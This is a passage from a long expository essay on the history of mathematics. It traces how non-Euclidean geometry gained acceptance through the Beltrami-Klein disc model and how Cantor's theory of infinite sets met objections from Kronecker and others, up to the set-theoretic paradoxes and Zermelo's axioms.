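Carl Friedrich Gauss had reached the same conclusions before either of them published. In an 1817 letter that Rowe quotes, he wrote that he was more and more convinced that nobody could prove the necessity of Euclidean geometry. He thought geometry belonged with mechanics rather than with arithmetic. By 1824 he had developed the geometry in which a triangle's angles sum to less than 180 degrees to his "entire satisfaction". He could solve every problem in it except finding the value of the constant, which reasoning alone could not determine. He published none of this, explaining to the astronomer Friedrich Bessel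 in 1829 that he feared the outcry of the Boeotians, proverbial dullards among the ancient Greeks, if he stated his views in full.

Gauss's letter shows that the most respected mathematician in Europe expected opposition and thought his reputation would not be enough to protect him. It is not evidence that the opposition occurred, since he was only predicting it. He praised both Bolyai and Lobachevsky in private letters, but the public learned of his opinions only in the 1860s, when his correspondence was published. Rowe blames the delay partly on "a lack of intellectual courage" among leading mathematicians, and thinks the history would have been quite different if Gauss had spoken publicly. This is plausible, although Gauss could not have offered a proof of consistency either. In the early 1840s he noted a connection between the new geometry and a certain kind of curved surface, and the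 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it curious that he did nothing with it.

In 1832 Mikhail Ostrogradsky, a leading Russian mathematician, reported to the St Petersburg Academy that he could not understand most of a work by Lobachevsky, that one of its integrals was wrong, and that it did not deserve the Academy's attention. He objected to the exposition and a calculation, but gave no argument for the parallel postulate.

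Most mathematicians had not read either author. Lobachevsky's first publications were in Russian, and Bolyai's was in Latin at the back of a textbook. Lobachevsky suspected that his work was too long and that the subject had gone out of fashion. In 1837 William Rowan Hamilton wrote, in the paper that introduced his number pairs, that no "candid and intelligent person" could doubt the main properties of parallel lines. This shows how confident people were in Euclid, but there is no sign that Hamilton was responding to the new geometry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts very few supporters before the 1860s, but most of the others had never seen the arguments, so they should not be counted as opponents.

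### Why doubt was reasonable before 1868

Even a reader who studied Lobachevsky carefully had good reason to hesitate. Lobachevsky had derived many theorems without meeting a contradiction, but the next theorem might still have led to one, since Saccheri had needed fourteen propositions to refute the obtuse case.

Lobachevsky had a better argument than this. He derived formulas connecting the sides and angles of a triangle, and pointed out that they become the formulas for triangles on a sphere if one replaces the sides a, b and c by a√−1, b√−1 and c√−1. For a right-angled triangle whose longest side is c, with lengths measured in units of k, his formula is equivalent to

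cosh c = cosh a × cosh b,

where cosh x stands for (e^x + e^(−x))/2. Putting ix in place of x turns cosh x into cos x, so the substitution gives cos c = cos a × cos b, which is a well-known theorem about the sphere. This is the same relationship between the hyperbola and the circle that Playfair had used to explain why imaginary numbers work. Lobachevsky called his system "imaginary geometry" because of a similar analogy, according to the University of St Andrews.

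The formulas convinced many geometers, even decades later. They are good evidence of consistency, because a contradiction between them would probably have appeared in spherical trigonometry too. But Lobachevsky had derived the formulas from his axioms without showing that the formulas were enough to make all the axioms true, so the axioms could still have contained a contradiction.

Lobachevsky and Bolyai both found a curved surface in their new three-dimensional space on which Euclid's plane geometry holds exactly, if certain curves are taken as the lines. This model of Euclid's geometry inside the new one shows that Euclid's plane geometry is consistent if Lobachevsky's is. Lobachevsky needed the converse, because it was the consistency of his geometry that was in doubt, not Euclid's.

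### A plane inside a circle

The Italian mathematician Eugenio Beltrami published the first model of non-Euclidean geometry within Euclidean geometry in 1868. The German mathematician Felix Klein restated it in 1871 in terms of projective geometry, which studies the properties that figures keep when projected from one plane onto another. The following version uses Klein's definition of distance.

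In the model, "point" means a point inside a circle of radius 1 in the Euclidean plane, and "line" means a chord of that circle without its endpoints. Any two points lie on exactly one line, because exactly one chord passes through them.

Take the horizontal chord from (−0.8, 0.6) to (0.8, 0.6), and consider the lines through the centre, O. Any diameter with a slope between −0.75 and 0.75 misses the chord, because it reaches the circle before rising to a height of 0.6. The diameters with slopes of 0.75 and −0.75 would meet the chord only at its endpoints, which are not in the model. So infinitely many lines through O never meet the given line, and the parallel postulate is false in this model.

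Chords are short, though, and Euclid requires lines that one can extend without limit. This is why the model needs its own definition of distance. Let P and Q be points on a chord with endpoints A and B, in the order A, P, Q, B. Then

distance from P to Q = (k/2) × log[(AQ × PB) / (AP × QB)],

where log is the natural logarithm and AQ, PB, AP and QB are ordinary lengths. Geometers call the fraction in square brackets a cross-ratio. If P and Q are the same point, it equals 1 and the distance is zero. If R is a third point beyond Q, multiplying the cross-ratio for P and Q by the one for Q and R gives the one for P and R. The logarithm turns this multiplication into addition, so distances along a line add up as they should. And as Q approaches B, the length QB shrinks to zero, so the distance grows without limit. Someone who walked outwards from O in equal steps of 0.693k would be 0.6 of the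 way to the circle after one step, 0.882 after two and 0.969 after three, and would never get there.

The model also needs a definition of equal figures. Two figures are equal if a movement of the disc onto itself carries one to the other while taking chords to chords and leaving cross-ratios unchanged. These movements can carry any point to any other, and any direction at the first point to any direction at the second. Angles at O are the same in the model as in the ordinary plane.

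We can now check Lobachevsky's formula. The perpendicular from O to the chord ends at (0, 0.6). Here A is (0, −1) and B is (0, 1), so the cross-ratio is (1.6 × 1)/(1 × 0.4) = 4 and the distance is (k/2) × log 4, or about 0.693k. The boundary line from O towards (0.8, 0.6) makes an angle with the perpendicular whose cosine is 0.6. That angle is about 53.1°, just as the formula predicts. For a chord at any other height r, the same calculation gives

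tan²(½Π) = (1 − r)/(1 + r) = e^(−2x/k),

which is Lobachevsky's formula again.

All of Euclid's assumptions about the plane, apart from the parallel postulate, are true of the disc. If someone had deduced the postulate from the others, we could replace "line" with "chord", "distance" with the logarithm, and so on throughout the proof. Its premises would all be true of the disc, so its conclusion would be too, and only one chord through O would miss the chord at height 0.6. More than one does, so no such proof exists, and the postulate is independent of the other assumptions. A contradiction in hyperbolic plane geometry would likewise become a contradiction about chords in Euclid's geometry, so hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is.

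This is a relative consistency result, like those for √2 and √−1. It does not establish anything about the space we live in. In 1899 David Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry* went a step further and reduced the consistency of Euclid's geometry to that of arithmetic.

### What Beltrami claimed

Beltrami wanted to find a real basis for Lobachevsky's plane geometry, and did not present his work as a proof that the postulate is independent. He found that basis in surfaces that curve like a saddle by the same amount at every point. If we take the shortest paths on such a surface as its lines, its small figures obey Lobachevsky's theorems. Beltrami treated the disc as a map of such a surface, with the shortest paths shown as straight chords. The best-known example, a trumpet-shaped surface called the pseudosphere, represents only part of the hyperbolic plane, and Hilbert proved in 1901 that no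 surface in ordinary space represents all of it. The disc can represent the whole plane because one can define distances on it without finding a surface to match.

Beltrami at first doubted that Lobachevsky's solid geometry could have a similar interpretation, but in a second paper the same year he dealt with spaces of any number of dimensions. The extension matters because the disc alone rules out only proofs that stay in the plane. Jules Houël, who had translated Lobachevsky into French, stated in 1870 that Beltrami's work made a proof by plane constructions impossible. This still needed to be said, because the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand had recently accepted a false proof of the postulate by a teacher named Carton.

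The presenter of Opinionated History of Mathematics thinks mathematicians could have found such models hundreds of years earlier, perhaps even in ancient Greece. They knew about chords but had no reason to let "line" mean anything other than a straight line. Rowe makes a similar point about the sphere. The Greeks knew its geometry well and used it in astronomy, but they did not regard great circles as another kind of straight line.

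### Objections that survived the model

The philosopher Immanuel Kant had argued that we know the truths of geometry independently of experience, but not by logic alone. He held that we know them by constructing figures in "pure intuition", our built-in way of representing space. The new geometry did not refute this, because if the axioms do not follow from logic, we should expect to be able to deny them without contradiction. A follower of Kant could accept every theorem of hyperbolic geometry and still insist that it describes no space we can picture.

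The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz replied in 1870 that we can picture Lobachevsky's space. He argued that picturing a space only requires working out the series of visual impressions someone in it would have, and that we can do this for Lobachevsky's. Many Kantians were unconvinced, and the two sides seem to have meant different things by picturing a space. *On the relativity of magnitudes* (Fay, 2024) gives a useful account of Helmholtz's alternative, in which the axioms of geometry define how a body must behave for us to call it rigid. Helmholtz had overlooked the new geometry in his first work on the subject, and concluded that an infinite space in which rigid bodies can move freely must be Euclidean. Beltrami wrote to him to point out the mistake.

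Helmholtz also imagined intelligent beings who live on the surface of a sphere and find that the angles of their triangles add up to more than 180°. In 1871 the English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons objected that these beings could still discover Euclid's geometry, because the smaller a triangle on a sphere is, the closer the sum of its angles is to 180°. He thought their surroundings would affect which theorems were useful to them but not which were true. Helmholtz replied, in essence, that being able to work out Euclid's system is different from having to accept its axioms as truths about one's own space. Jevons's point about small triangles does not favour Euclid, because the angles of small triangles also add up to nearly 180° in hyperbolic geometry, and the geometries differ noticeably only for large figures.

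The Belgian philosopher Joseph Delboeuf read Lobachevsky early but still defended Euclid. According to Fay, he held that geometry must let us consider a figure's shape independently of its size. Hyperbolic geometry does not allow this, since the angles of a triangle determine its area. Delboeuf's reasoning is valid, but his premise is essentially the one Wallis had used, and anyone who doubts the parallel postulate can doubt that too. Fay defends Delboeuf by arguing that the premise belongs to our concept of space and is not a claim about how real bodies behave. If so, the premise is a reason to prefer Euclid's geometry, but it has no bearing on whether the other geometries are consistent.

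Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll, also looked for a more convincing premise. His play *Euclid and his Modern Rivals*, in which Euclid's ghost defends the *Elements* against newer textbooks, is about teaching, and Rowe notes that none of the rival books mentions non-Euclidean geometry. But in *A New Theory of Parallels*, first published in 1888 and later revised, Dodgson proposed to replace the postulate with an assumption about circles. In its later form, it says that if a four-sided figure with equal sides and angles is inscribed in a circle, its area is greater than that of any one of the four pieces left over. In hyperbolic geometry this is true of small circles and false of large ones, because no four-sided figure can have an area greater than 2πk², while the area of a circle can grow without limit. The assumption looks obvious in any drawing, and is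 easier to believe than Euclid's, mainly because the circles we can draw are small.

Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, objected to the very use of models. After reading the opening of Hilbert's *Foundations of Geometry*, he wrote to Hilbert that "point" and "line" already have meanings, and that axioms are truths about the things they name. For Frege, Euclid's postulate and its denial could not both be axioms, because one of them is false. If we let "line" mean "chord", then in his view we are no longer talking about lines, so he did not see how facts about chords could show anything about Euclid's postulate.

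The best answer to this rests on what a proof is. The German mathematician Moritz Pasch had argued in 1882 that a geometrical deduction must not depend on the meanings of the geometrical terms, because otherwise it relies on an unstated premise. A proof of the postulate that met this standard would work as well for chords as for lines, and the disc shows that it cannot work for chords. Frege could reply that a proof might use the meaning of "straight line", but then he would have to state explicitly what it used, and that statement would be a new axiom. Rowe reports that most mathematicians, so far as they understood the dispute, sided with Hilbert.

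### The question of physical space

Lobachevsky and Bolyai both thought that observation would have to decide which geometry is true. In 1840 Lobachevsky reported that the angle sum of triangles we can measure differs from 180° by less than a hundredth of a second of arc. Gauss may have run a similar test on a triangle formed by three German mountains, although some historians consider the story a myth. The triangle's sides were roughly 70, 85 and 107 kilometres long, so its area was about 2,900 square kilometres. By the area formula, its angles would fall short of 180° by one second of arc only if k were about 25,000 kilometres, or four times the radius of the Earth. If k were much larger, the shortfall would be too small for a surveyor to detect.

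In 1879 the German philosopher Hermann Lotze argued that if astronomers found a large triangle whose angles did not add up to 180°, we should keep Euclid's geometry and conclude that light does not travel in straight lines. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré agreed that this would be possible, but pointed out that we could instead keep the straight rays and give up Euclid. Since no experiment could force the choice, he thought that we adopt Euclid's geometry by convention because it is the simplest. Lotze's argument therefore protects Euclid's geometry from refutation only by making it a choice, which its defenders had not wanted.

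Poincaré illustrated his view with a disc in which every object changes size in the same way with its distance from the centre. Its inhabitants would measure a non-Euclidean geometry, while we would say that their space is Euclidean and that a force distorts their rulers. The Italian mathematician Federigo Enriques objected in 1906 that the inhabitants would be right. We can detect the effects of heat because we can vary it and because it changes some things more than others. He argued that a "force" that affects everything equally, and that nobody can alter even in principle, is just part of the geometry. His argument is a good reason not to call every choice of geometry a mere convention, but it does not show that reason alone can tell us which one is true.

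Albert Einstein said in a 1921 lecture that the theorems of geometry are certain as consequences of their axioms, but that they describe the world only if we add a claim about how real objects, such as rigid bodies or rays of light, behave. That claim can be wrong even if every proof is correct. Einstein added that he could not have formulated the theory of relativity without this view of geometry.

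## Cantor's infinite sets: refusing the objects of the proof

Mathematicians defended imaginary numbers and non-Euclidean geometry with models built from things the critics already accepted, such as pairs of real numbers or chords of a circle. Nobody could defend Georg Cantor's theory of infinite sets this way, because any model of it has to contain completed infinite collections, which his critics rejected.

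Cantor (1845–1918) taught at the University of Halle in Germany. His best-known theorem says that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although there are infinitely many of both. It presupposes actual infinity, the idea that an infinite collection can be a completed object. Most earlier mathematicians recognised only processes that never end, such as counting. In a letter of 1831 that Dauben quotes in *Cantor's Philosophy of the Infinite*, Carl Friedrich Gauss protested against using an infinite quantity as a completed one, and called the infinite a mere manner of speaking about limits.

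### Counting by pairing

Someone who cannot count can still check that there are as many cups as saucers by putting one cup on each saucer. Cantor applied this test to infinite sets. Two sets have the same size if there is a one-to-one correspondence between them, which pairs each member of one with exactly one member of the other and leaves no member unpaired. The whole numbers 1, 2, 3, … and the even numbers have the same size, because we can pair each n with 2n. So an infinite set can be the same size as a part of itself.

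Followers of Aristotle had used similar facts to argue that infinite numbers are impossible. If adding 1 to an infinite number leaves it unchanged, they said, the infinite number "annihilates" the 1, and numbers do not behave like that. Cantor replied that this argument is circular, because it assumes that infinite numbers must obey the laws of finite ones. He also described infinite numbers that do change when 1 is added to them. His ordinal numbers describe the order in which things are arranged, and he wrote ω for the order of 1, 2, 3, … . If we put an extra item in front of the others, there is still a first item, a second and so on, so 1 + ω = ω. If we put it after all the others, the arrangement has a last item, so ω + 1 differs from ω.

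A set is countable if we can list its members so that each has a numbered place. The positive fractions are countable because we can list those whose numerator and denominator add up to 2, then 3, and so on, leaving out repeats. The algebraic numbers, which are the solutions of equations such as x² − 2 = 0 with whole-number coefficients, are also countable. We can give each equation a total by adding its degree to the absolute values of its coefficients. Only finitely many equations have any given total, and each has finitely many solutions, so we can list the solutions total by total.

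### The diagonal argument

Cantor presented his shortest proof that the real numbers are not countable in 1891, at the first meeting of the German Mathematicians' Union, as Dauben recounts in *Georg Cantor and the Battle for Transfinite Set Theory*. The familiar version uses decimals. Suppose someone offers a list of real numbers between 0 and 1 that begins like this:

| Place in the list | 1st digit | 2nd digit | 3rd digit | 4th digit | 5th digit |
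|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **3** | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | **5** | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | **2** | 8 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | **1** |

We can build a new number b from the diagonal by replacing each 5 with a 4 and every other digit with a 5. The diagonal digits 3, 5, 5, 2, 1 give b = 0.54455… . This number differs from the first number on the list in the first digit, from the second in the second digit, and so on, so it is nowhere on the list. (Some numbers have two decimal forms, such as 0.5000… and 0.4999…, but a number written only with 4s and 5s has just one.) Adding b to the list does not help, because the same rule then produces another missing number. So no list contains every real number between 0 and 1.

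Working out five digits of b takes only five rows and five columns. But to conclude that b is missing from the whole list, we must treat the list as having an nth row for every n, and b as a definite number even though nobody will ever finish writing it. The final claim, that the set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers, compares two infinite sets as completed objects.

### Refutations that failed

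In *An Editor Recalls Some Hopeless Papers*, Hodges (1998) analyses attempts by about two dozen people to refute Cantor's argument. He received their papers as a referee or editor over about twenty years and rejected them all. Nearly all the writers were amateurs. He describes their reasoning in his own words, partly for legal reasons, so the study is one editor's interpretation and not a systematic survey.

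Several writers never said which step was wrong. They argued that Cantor should have numbered the list differently, so that some whole numbers came after infinitely many others and were free to label the missing number b. Hodges answers that a different argument's failure to reach Cantor's conclusion has no bearing on Cantor's argument. The proof also applies to the new numbering, which leaves out some other real number. Other writers wanted to allow whole numbers with infinitely many digits to the left. Hodges wrote back that one can pair such "numbers" with the real numbers, but that they are not what "natural number" means.

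Two writers made mistakes of logic. One accepted that every list leaves out some real number but denied that this means no list contains them all. The other thought Cantor had proved that one particular number b is missing from every list, which is absurd, since anyone can write a list that starts with b. People make the same mistake when they infer "there is something that causes everything" from "everything has a cause". Hodges looked for an explanation in psychological research on reasoning and was disappointed. He concluded that a person can fully understand two sentences and still fail to notice how they are logically related.

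Hodges has more sympathy with the writers who objected to the proof's instructions. One complained that nobody can write out an infinite table, and a well-known textbook by the logician Stephen Kleene does tell readers to write the infinite decimals one below another. Another complained that Cantor had no right to assume that a list exists. Cantor assumes this only for the sake of argument, but Hodges shows that even the distinguished logician Evert Beth wrote as though assuming something were a way of knowing it.

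Hodges guesses that the diagonal argument attracts so many attacks because it is often the first proof people meet whose conclusion matches nothing in their experience or visual imagination, so the proof is their only reason to accept it. Brady and Rush (2008), in *What Is Wrong with Cantor's Diagonal Argument?*, describe students who find infinite sets quite plausible but cannot accept that they come in more than one size. Hodges thinks some of the writers he discusses disliked the conclusion and simply disallowed a step that led to it. To reject a premise on those grounds, they would have had to identify it and give up the other results that depend on it.

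### The proof of 1874 and what a finitist can accept

Cantor's first published proof, from 1874, uses intervals instead of digits. For example, the fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed as 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4, 1/5, 2/5 and so on. The first two, 1/2 and 1/3, are the ends of the first interval. The next two fractions on the list that fall inside it, 2/5 and 3/7, are the ends of a smaller interval, and the next two inside that are 5/12 and 7/17. The intervals close in on √2 − 1, or 0.41421…, which is not on the list because it is not a fraction.

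The method works for any list of real numbers. Each step uses up at least two more places on the list, so after n steps none of the first 2n numbers is inside the current interval. A number inside all the intervals therefore cannot be on the list. (If at some stage fewer than two listed numbers remain inside, almost any number in that interval is missing from the list.) The proof assumes that some number always lies inside all the intervals. This is true of the real numbers as Cantor and Richard Dedekind had each defined them in 1872, using infinite collections of fractions, but the example shows that it is false if "number" means "fraction".

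A finitist, who rejects completed infinite collections, can still use much of Cantor's argument. Suppose the list is a rule that gives the nth number to whatever accuracy we ask for. The decimal version of the diagonal argument then has a small difficulty, because we cannot always get exact digits from approximations. A number that agrees with 0.5 as far as anyone has calculated might begin with 0.4 or with 0.5. We can avoid this by adapting the interval method. At each step, we divide the current interval into thirds, approximate the next number on the list closely enough to find an outer third that it misses, and continue inside that third. This gives us a rule for calculating a number that is not on the list, as accurately as we like.

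Tait (1999), in *Cantor and Kronecker*, points out that Cantor's 1874 proof is constructive by the standards of Errett Bishop, an American mathematician who in the 1960s rebuilt much of analysis without completed infinities. But Tait adds that Leopold Kronecker, Cantor's main opponent, would still have rejected it, because his stricter finitism excluded the idea of an arbitrary list of real numbers. Kronecker could follow every step, but he would have denied that the proof was about legitimate mathematical objects.

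Ludwig Wittgenstein read the diagonal argument even more modestly. According to Hodges, he thought its only purpose was to stop someone who keeps trying to list all the irrational numbers. On this reading, the argument is useful advice but does not show anything about the sizes of sets. None of Hodges's amateurs took this view.

### "I see it, but I don't believe it"

In January 1874 Cantor asked Dedekind whether one could pair the points of a square with the points of a line. A point in a square takes two numbers to locate and a point on a line takes only one, so Cantor thought the answer was obviously no and a proof almost unnecessary. By June 1877 he had decided the answer was yes. *Was Cantor Surprised?* (Gouvêa, 2011) follows the letters in which Cantor tried to prove it.

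Cantor first tried alternating the digits of the two numbers that locate a point in the square. The point with x = 0.2727… and y = 0.1111… corresponds to the number 0.21712171… on the line. Where a number has two decimal forms, Cantor chose the one that ends in 9s. Dedekind found the flaw within two days. The number 0.12010101… corresponds to no point, because its odd-numbered digits form 0.1000…, which Cantor's rule replaces with 0.0999… . Cantor had therefore paired the square with only part of the line. Mathematicians later repaired the proof by alternating blocks of digits, each ending at its first nonzero digit. The number 0.12010101… then splits into the blocks 1, 2, 01, 01, 01, …, which give x = 0.10101… and y = 0.20101… .

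Cantor admitted the mistake by postcard the next day, but said it affected only the proof, not the result. On 25 June he sent a more complicated proof, in which one step required infinitely many adjustments that he did not fully explain. After four days without an answer, he wrote that until Dedekind agreed, he could only say "je le vois, mais je ne le crois pas" ("I see it, but I don't believe it").

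Gouvêa argues that Cantor wrote this because he was worried about the proof, though many writers have taken it to mean that he could not believe a theorem he had proved. Gouvêa's reading fits the letters better. On 25 June Cantor had called himself convinced that the answer was yes, and had already started drawing conclusions from it about the foundations of geometry. In the letter with the famous sentence, he asks for a decision on whether the argument is correct and explains its most doubtful step. But he also wrote that he had no peace of mind because the results were unexpected and new even to him. The surprising conclusion made him want a second opinion on the proof, which was sensible because Dedekind had recently found a gap in his first one.

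Dedekind replied on 2 July that he had found no gap and was certain that the theorem was correct, but he did not accept Cantor's suggestion that geometers were wrong to define the dimension of a space by how many coordinates it needs. He answered that geometers had always tacitly assumed that the coordinates vary continuously, and that Cantor's pairing had a "frightful, dizzying discontinuity". In the version with alternating digits, for example, 0.4999… corresponds to the point (0.5, 1) at the top of the square, while numbers only slightly larger correspond to points near (0.5, 0) at the bottom. Dedekind conjectured that no continuous pairing is possible between spaces of different dimensions. Cantor answered that he too had wanted to prove the geometers' assumption. L. E. J. Brouwer proved Dedekind's conjecture in 1910.

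### Kronecker on definitions

Kronecker, a professor in Berlin who had taught Cantor, wanted to found all of mathematics on the whole numbers. He never published a full statement of his views, so Edwards, in *Kronecker's Place in History*, reconstructs them mainly from Kronecker's mathematics. Kronecker thought a good definition should tell us how to calculate with the thing it defines. In 1882, for instance, he wrote that the definition of an irreducible polynomial (one that cannot be factorised) lacks a secure basis until there is a method for deciding whether a given polynomial is irreducible.

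Edwards compares how Kronecker and Dedekind dealt with a problem about prime factors. Every whole number above 1 has only one factorisation into primes, but this fails in some larger systems of numbers. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be broken down further. Dedekind restored unique factorisation by introducing "ideals", which are infinite sets of numbers. He considered the definition complete even without a test for whether a number belongs to a given ideal. Kronecker instead defined "divisors" by rules of calculation that amount to such a test. According to Edwards, Kronecker would have settled for a definition like Dedekind's only as a last resort.

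Kronecker could accept √2 by this standard, because the rule for multiplying pairs of fractions tells us how to calculate with it. An arbitrary real number has no similar rule, so for Kronecker "the set of all real numbers" is not a proper definition, and a theorem about its size is not about anything. Tait notes that this objection applies equally to the analysis of Karl Weierstrass, Kronecker's colleague in Berlin, and that the passages he had cited from Kronecker do not deal with Cantor's infinite numbers.

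One of Cantor's several answers to finitists was that they rely on completed infinities themselves. When a finitist says that for every number N there is a larger number n, Cantor argued, the n must come from a collection that already exists, just as a traveller who can always go further needs a road that is already there. A finitist can reply that a rule for building the next stretch of road is enough. Cantor also argued that his infinite numbers and the irrational numbers must be accepted or rejected together, since both depend on infinite sets. This was a strong argument against mathematicians who followed Weierstrass, but Kronecker was willing to reject both.

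Cantor's most important answer was that mathematics is free to introduce any concept that is consistent and has definite relations to the concepts already in use. On this view, Kronecker's demand for calculation is a preference, not a condition that mathematical objects must meet to exist. But Cantor had no proof that his theory was consistent. Edwards says most mathematicians rejected views like Kronecker's because they thought too much mathematics would be lost. Bishop later showed that mathematicians could keep more of it than they had expected, though often with longer proofs.

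### How Kronecker and others treated Cantor

Popular biographies, notably E. T. Bell's *Men of Mathematics* (1937), say that Cantor's enemies drove him to a breakdown. Dauben rejects this and attributes the breakdown of 1884 to manic depression. He says that sensational accounts trivialise serious objections to Cantor's theory, but he still believes that Kronecker used his influence against Cantor from early on.

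The title of Cantor's 1874 paper, "On a Property of the Collection of All Real Algebraic Numbers", mentions the countable set but leaves out the more important result, that the real numbers are uncountable. Kronecker was an editor of *Crelle's Journal*, where the paper appeared, and Dauben thinks the title was meant to get it past him. Kronecker had already delayed a paper by Cantor's colleague Eduard Heine, who complained about it in a letter of 1870. Cantor told Dedekind that the restrained presentation was partly due to "conditions in Berlin", but did not explain what he meant. The historians Walter Purkert and Hans Joachim Ilgauds suggest a simpler reason for the title, that Weierstrass was mainly interested in the result about algebraic numbers. Cantor may have had both reasons.

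Quanta Magazine's *The Man Who Stole Infinity* (2026) adds that Kronecker disliked Dedekind, so a paper naming Dedekind might never have appeared. In 2025 the mathematician and journalist Demian Goos found a lost letter of 30 November 1873 in which Dedekind sent Cantor a proof that the algebraic numbers are countable. Cantor published this proof without naming Dedekind, along with Dedekind's simplified version of Cantor's uncountability proof. But Cantor discovered that the real numbers are uncountable, as Goos himself writes in a passage quoted in the discussion of Daily Nous' *Cantor's Plagiarism*.

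Kronecker also held up Cantor's paper on the line and the square, which appeared in 1878. Quanta Magazine puts the delay at several months, while Dauben's 1978 article *Georg Cantor* puts it at more than a year. Cantor never submitted anything to the journal again. In 1884 he told the Swedish mathematician Gösta Mittag-Leffler that Kronecker was preparing an article to show that modern function theory and set theory had no real significance.

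Edwards found little evidence that Kronecker was hostile or aggressive, and thinks he had the manners of a gentleman. He says Kronecker insisted that mathematical disagreements should not affect personal relations, and that Cantor was suspicious of many people, including allies such as Weierstrass and Mittag-Leffler. Edwards openly wants to restore Kronecker's reputation, but he is right that much of the case against Kronecker comes from Cantor's side. For example, Dauben's source for the insults "renegade" and "corrupter of youth" is an article published in 1927, 36 years after Kronecker's death. Heine's letter is better evidence because it was written at the time and is independent of Cantor. It shows that Kronecker was prepared to obstruct work he thought unsound, but not that he acted from malice. Even if he did, that would not affect the merits of his argument about definitions.

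Some of the discouragement came from Cantor's friend Mittag-Leffler, who published French translations of Cantor's papers in his journal *Acta Mathematica* but persuaded him to leave out the philosophy. In 1885 he advised Cantor to withdraw a new paper on types of order from the journal, because it contained too few concrete results and might damage Cantor's reputation. *An Unpublished Paper by Georg Cantor* describes Cantor as isolated in Halle and dependent on letters from friendly colleagues. Mittag-Leffler was his main correspondent from 1882, so the advice must have carried great weight. Mittag-Leffler doubted that other mathematicians would see the point of the proofs, but he did not claim that the proofs were wrong.

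Two well-known quotations make the opposition sound cruder than it was. Kronecker supposedly said that he did not know whether philosophy or theology predominated in Cantor's theory, but that there was no mathematics in it. This quotation usually appears without an original source, and Dauben does not include it among the insults he lists. Henri Poincaré supposedly said that later generations would regard set theory as a disease from which they had recovered. Dauben repeats a version of this remark, citing Poincaré's 1908 address on the future of mathematics, but Franzen (2005), in *Quotation of Brouwer on Cantor*, calls it extremely dubious. Today in Science History finds no support for it and suggests that it grew out of a different sentence. In the address, Poincaré was discussing the paradoxes of set theory. He recommended introducing only things that one can define completely in a finite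 number of words, and said that whatever the remedy, mathematicians could look forward to the pleasure of a doctor following a beautiful pathological case. His objection is much closer to Kronecker's than to the remark about disease.

### The paradoxes

The critics were right that careless reasoning about infinite sets leads to contradictions. Cantor and his early followers had largely assumed, wrongly, that for any clearly stated property there is a set of all the things that have it.

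In 1897 the Italian mathematician Cesare Burali-Forti published a contradiction about ordinal numbers. The ordinals before any given point, taken in order, have an ordinal of their own that is greater than each of them. For example, 0, 1, 2 is an arrangement of three things, so its ordinal is 3. A set of all ordinals would therefore have an ordinal greater than every ordinal, including itself.

Another contradiction comes directly from the diagonal argument, which Cantor had used in 1891 to prove that every set has more subsets than members. Suppose someone pairs each member x of a set with a subset f(x). Let D be the set of all x that do not belong to their own f(x). Then for every x, exactly one of D and f(x) contains x, just as b and the nth number on the list differ in the nth digit. So D is a subset that is not paired with any member. But the set of all sets contains all its own subsets,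 because they are sets, so it cannot have more subsets than members.

Bertrand Russell reduced this to its simplest form. If we pair every set with itself, D becomes the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If D is a member of itself, then by definition it is not, and if it is not, then it is. In 1902 Russell sent this paradox to Gottlob Frege, whose system of logic allowed such a set, and he published it in 1903. IMA's *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme* (2026) explains why the paradox was troubling. In 1900 David Hilbert had argued that a consistency proof would establish that the real numbers exist. By 1904 mathematicians knew that ideas they had considered harmless made set theory contradictory, so they needed to show that its methods could work at all.

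Cantor had noticed the problem himself. In letters to Hilbert in 1897 and to Dedekind in 1899, he called collections such as the collection of all ordinals "inconsistent" and said they were not sets. Dauben thinks Cantor may already have known this in 1883, when he wrote in theological terms about an absolute infinity beyond mathematical determination. But Cantor had published no clear rule for telling which collections are sets, so by his own standard of consistency his critics could reasonably ask for one. The paradoxes do not specifically support Kronecker's objection, because they arise from collections far larger than the set of real numbers he had objected to, and he died in 1891, before anyone published them.

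### Axioms, uses and the remaining objections

In 1908 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published axioms that state which sets exist. The most important change was that a property no longer defines a set by itself, but only picks out members of a set we already have. Russell's argument then becomes a proof that no set contains everything. Given any set A, let R be the set of members of A that are not members of themselves. If R were in A, we would get Russell's contradiction, so R is not in A. The diagonal argument about real numbers still works, because it doesn't use a set of all sets.

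Zermelo's axioms also state that an infinite set exists and that every set has a set of all its subsets. A finitist can now say exactly which premises to reject, which would have been difficult in 1874.

By then set theory had also become useful. Cantor had developed it from a problem about trigonometric series, where he needed to describe infinite sets of exceptional points. His theorem gave a new proof that some real numbers are transcendental, meaning not algebraic, because the algebraic numbers are countable and the real numbers are not. The distinction between countable and uncountable sets also became important in the theory of length and area. We can cover the first member of a countable set with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The intervals have total length ε, which can be as small as we like, so a countable set has length zero. At the first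 International Congress of Mathematicians, in 1897, speakers described uses of set theory in analysis. The first problem on Hilbert's 1900 list was Cantor's conjecture that no set is larger than the whole numbers and smaller than the real numbers (Rowe, *On the Origins of Cantor's Paradox*, 2023).

Mathematicians have used Zermelo's axioms, with some later additions, for more than a century without finding a contradiction. This is good evidence that the axioms are consistent, but not the kind of guarantee that Hamilton's pairs gave for complex numbers. Kurt Gödel's work of 1931 implies that if the axioms are consistent, ordinary arithmetic is too weak to prove their consistency. So if a critic accepts only the whole numbers, nobody can give them a relative consistency proof based on those numbers.

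The objection to completed infinities has therefore survived. Edwards named Poincaré, Brouwer, Hermann Weyl and Bishop as mathematicians who broadly shared Kronecker's view, and expected computers to increase support for the demand that definitions be usable in calculations. These critics accept that the whole numbers go on without end. Ultrafinitists doubt even that, and some question the existence of finite numbers too large for anyone to count to.

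## Proofs of existence without construction: Hilbert's theorem and the axiom of choice

Kronecker complained that nobody can calculate with an arbitrary infinite set. A similar complaint applies to non-constructive proofs about ordinary numbers and polynomials. For example, the argument using √2 raised to the power √2 shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational, but it doesn't determine which of two candidates is the example.

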